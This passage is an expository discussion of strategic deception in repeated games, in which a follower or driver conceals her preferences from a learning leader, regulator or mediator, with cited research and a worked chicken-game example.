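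Zhang and colleagues' guarantee does not cover this case, because Row's regret on the test days is a steady 0.5. Regret measures her choices against the alternatives at the payments she was offered. It doesn't count the better offers that her refusals bring later, so a player who conceals her preferences can have high regret and still end up better off.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes this strategy in games where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds. If the follower consistently behaves as if they had different payoffs, the leader learns the best policy for those payoffs instead of the follower's real ones. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) considers a follower who never stops pretending.

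Araldo and colleagues object that much of this work makes deception too easy by letting the follower report a false type. In their model, a regulator offers people subsidies for choices such as taking public transport, and infers their preferences from what they do. A person who wants a bigger subsidy must keep acting against her preferences until the regulator is convinced. They derive an upper limit on what she can gain. This limit is lower when the types are harder to tell apart, so a regulator who learns slowly may be better off than one who learns fast.

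Impatience also limits deception. Suppose Row values each day's payoff at nine-tenths of the previous day's. An extra 0.8 a day forever is worth 8 to her if it starts at once. If the mediator waits 30 days before acting on what she has learned, it is worth only about 0.34, so Row would not give up 1.5 even once to get it. But a mediator will rarely know how patient a driver is. *Learning to Lead* (2025) studies a principal who doesn't know how patient an agent is, when the agent may misrepresent both actions and private information.

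Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, study how much a follower can harm a leader by concealing his type. The leader estimates the type from noisy observations of his actions, and he knows her method. The paper limits the sum of his squared deviations from his best immediate response. If this limit is fixed, she can keep her total loss from not knowing his type growing only logarithmically with the number of rounds. If the limit grows in proportion to the number of rounds, her loss does too under any learning rule, because a leader who could tell two similar types apart very accurately would give one of them a good reason to imitate the other.

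Güçlü and colleagues also find that a little manipulation can help the leader, by offsetting a bias in her estimates. In chicken, concealment can help Row by changing which device the mediator chooses. Suppose the mediator uses estimates of r to choose the device with the highest combined payoff. Row's r is 1/2, but she obeys "yield" as if it were 1/4. The mediator then draws YY, YD and DY with probabilities 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. Row's expected payoff from obeying is 5.71, compared with 5.25 if she had been honest, while Column's falls from 5.25 to 5.

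If both drivers act as though they do not care about winning, the mediator tells both to yield every day, and each gets 6 a day. A driver who dared instead would gain 1 that day. But once the mediator had worked out that driver's true r, she would tell that driver to yield every day and the other to dare one day in three, and the first driver's expected payoff would fall to 14/3 a day. Two patient drivers would therefore keep pretending, and the mediator would go on believing that neither wanted to win.
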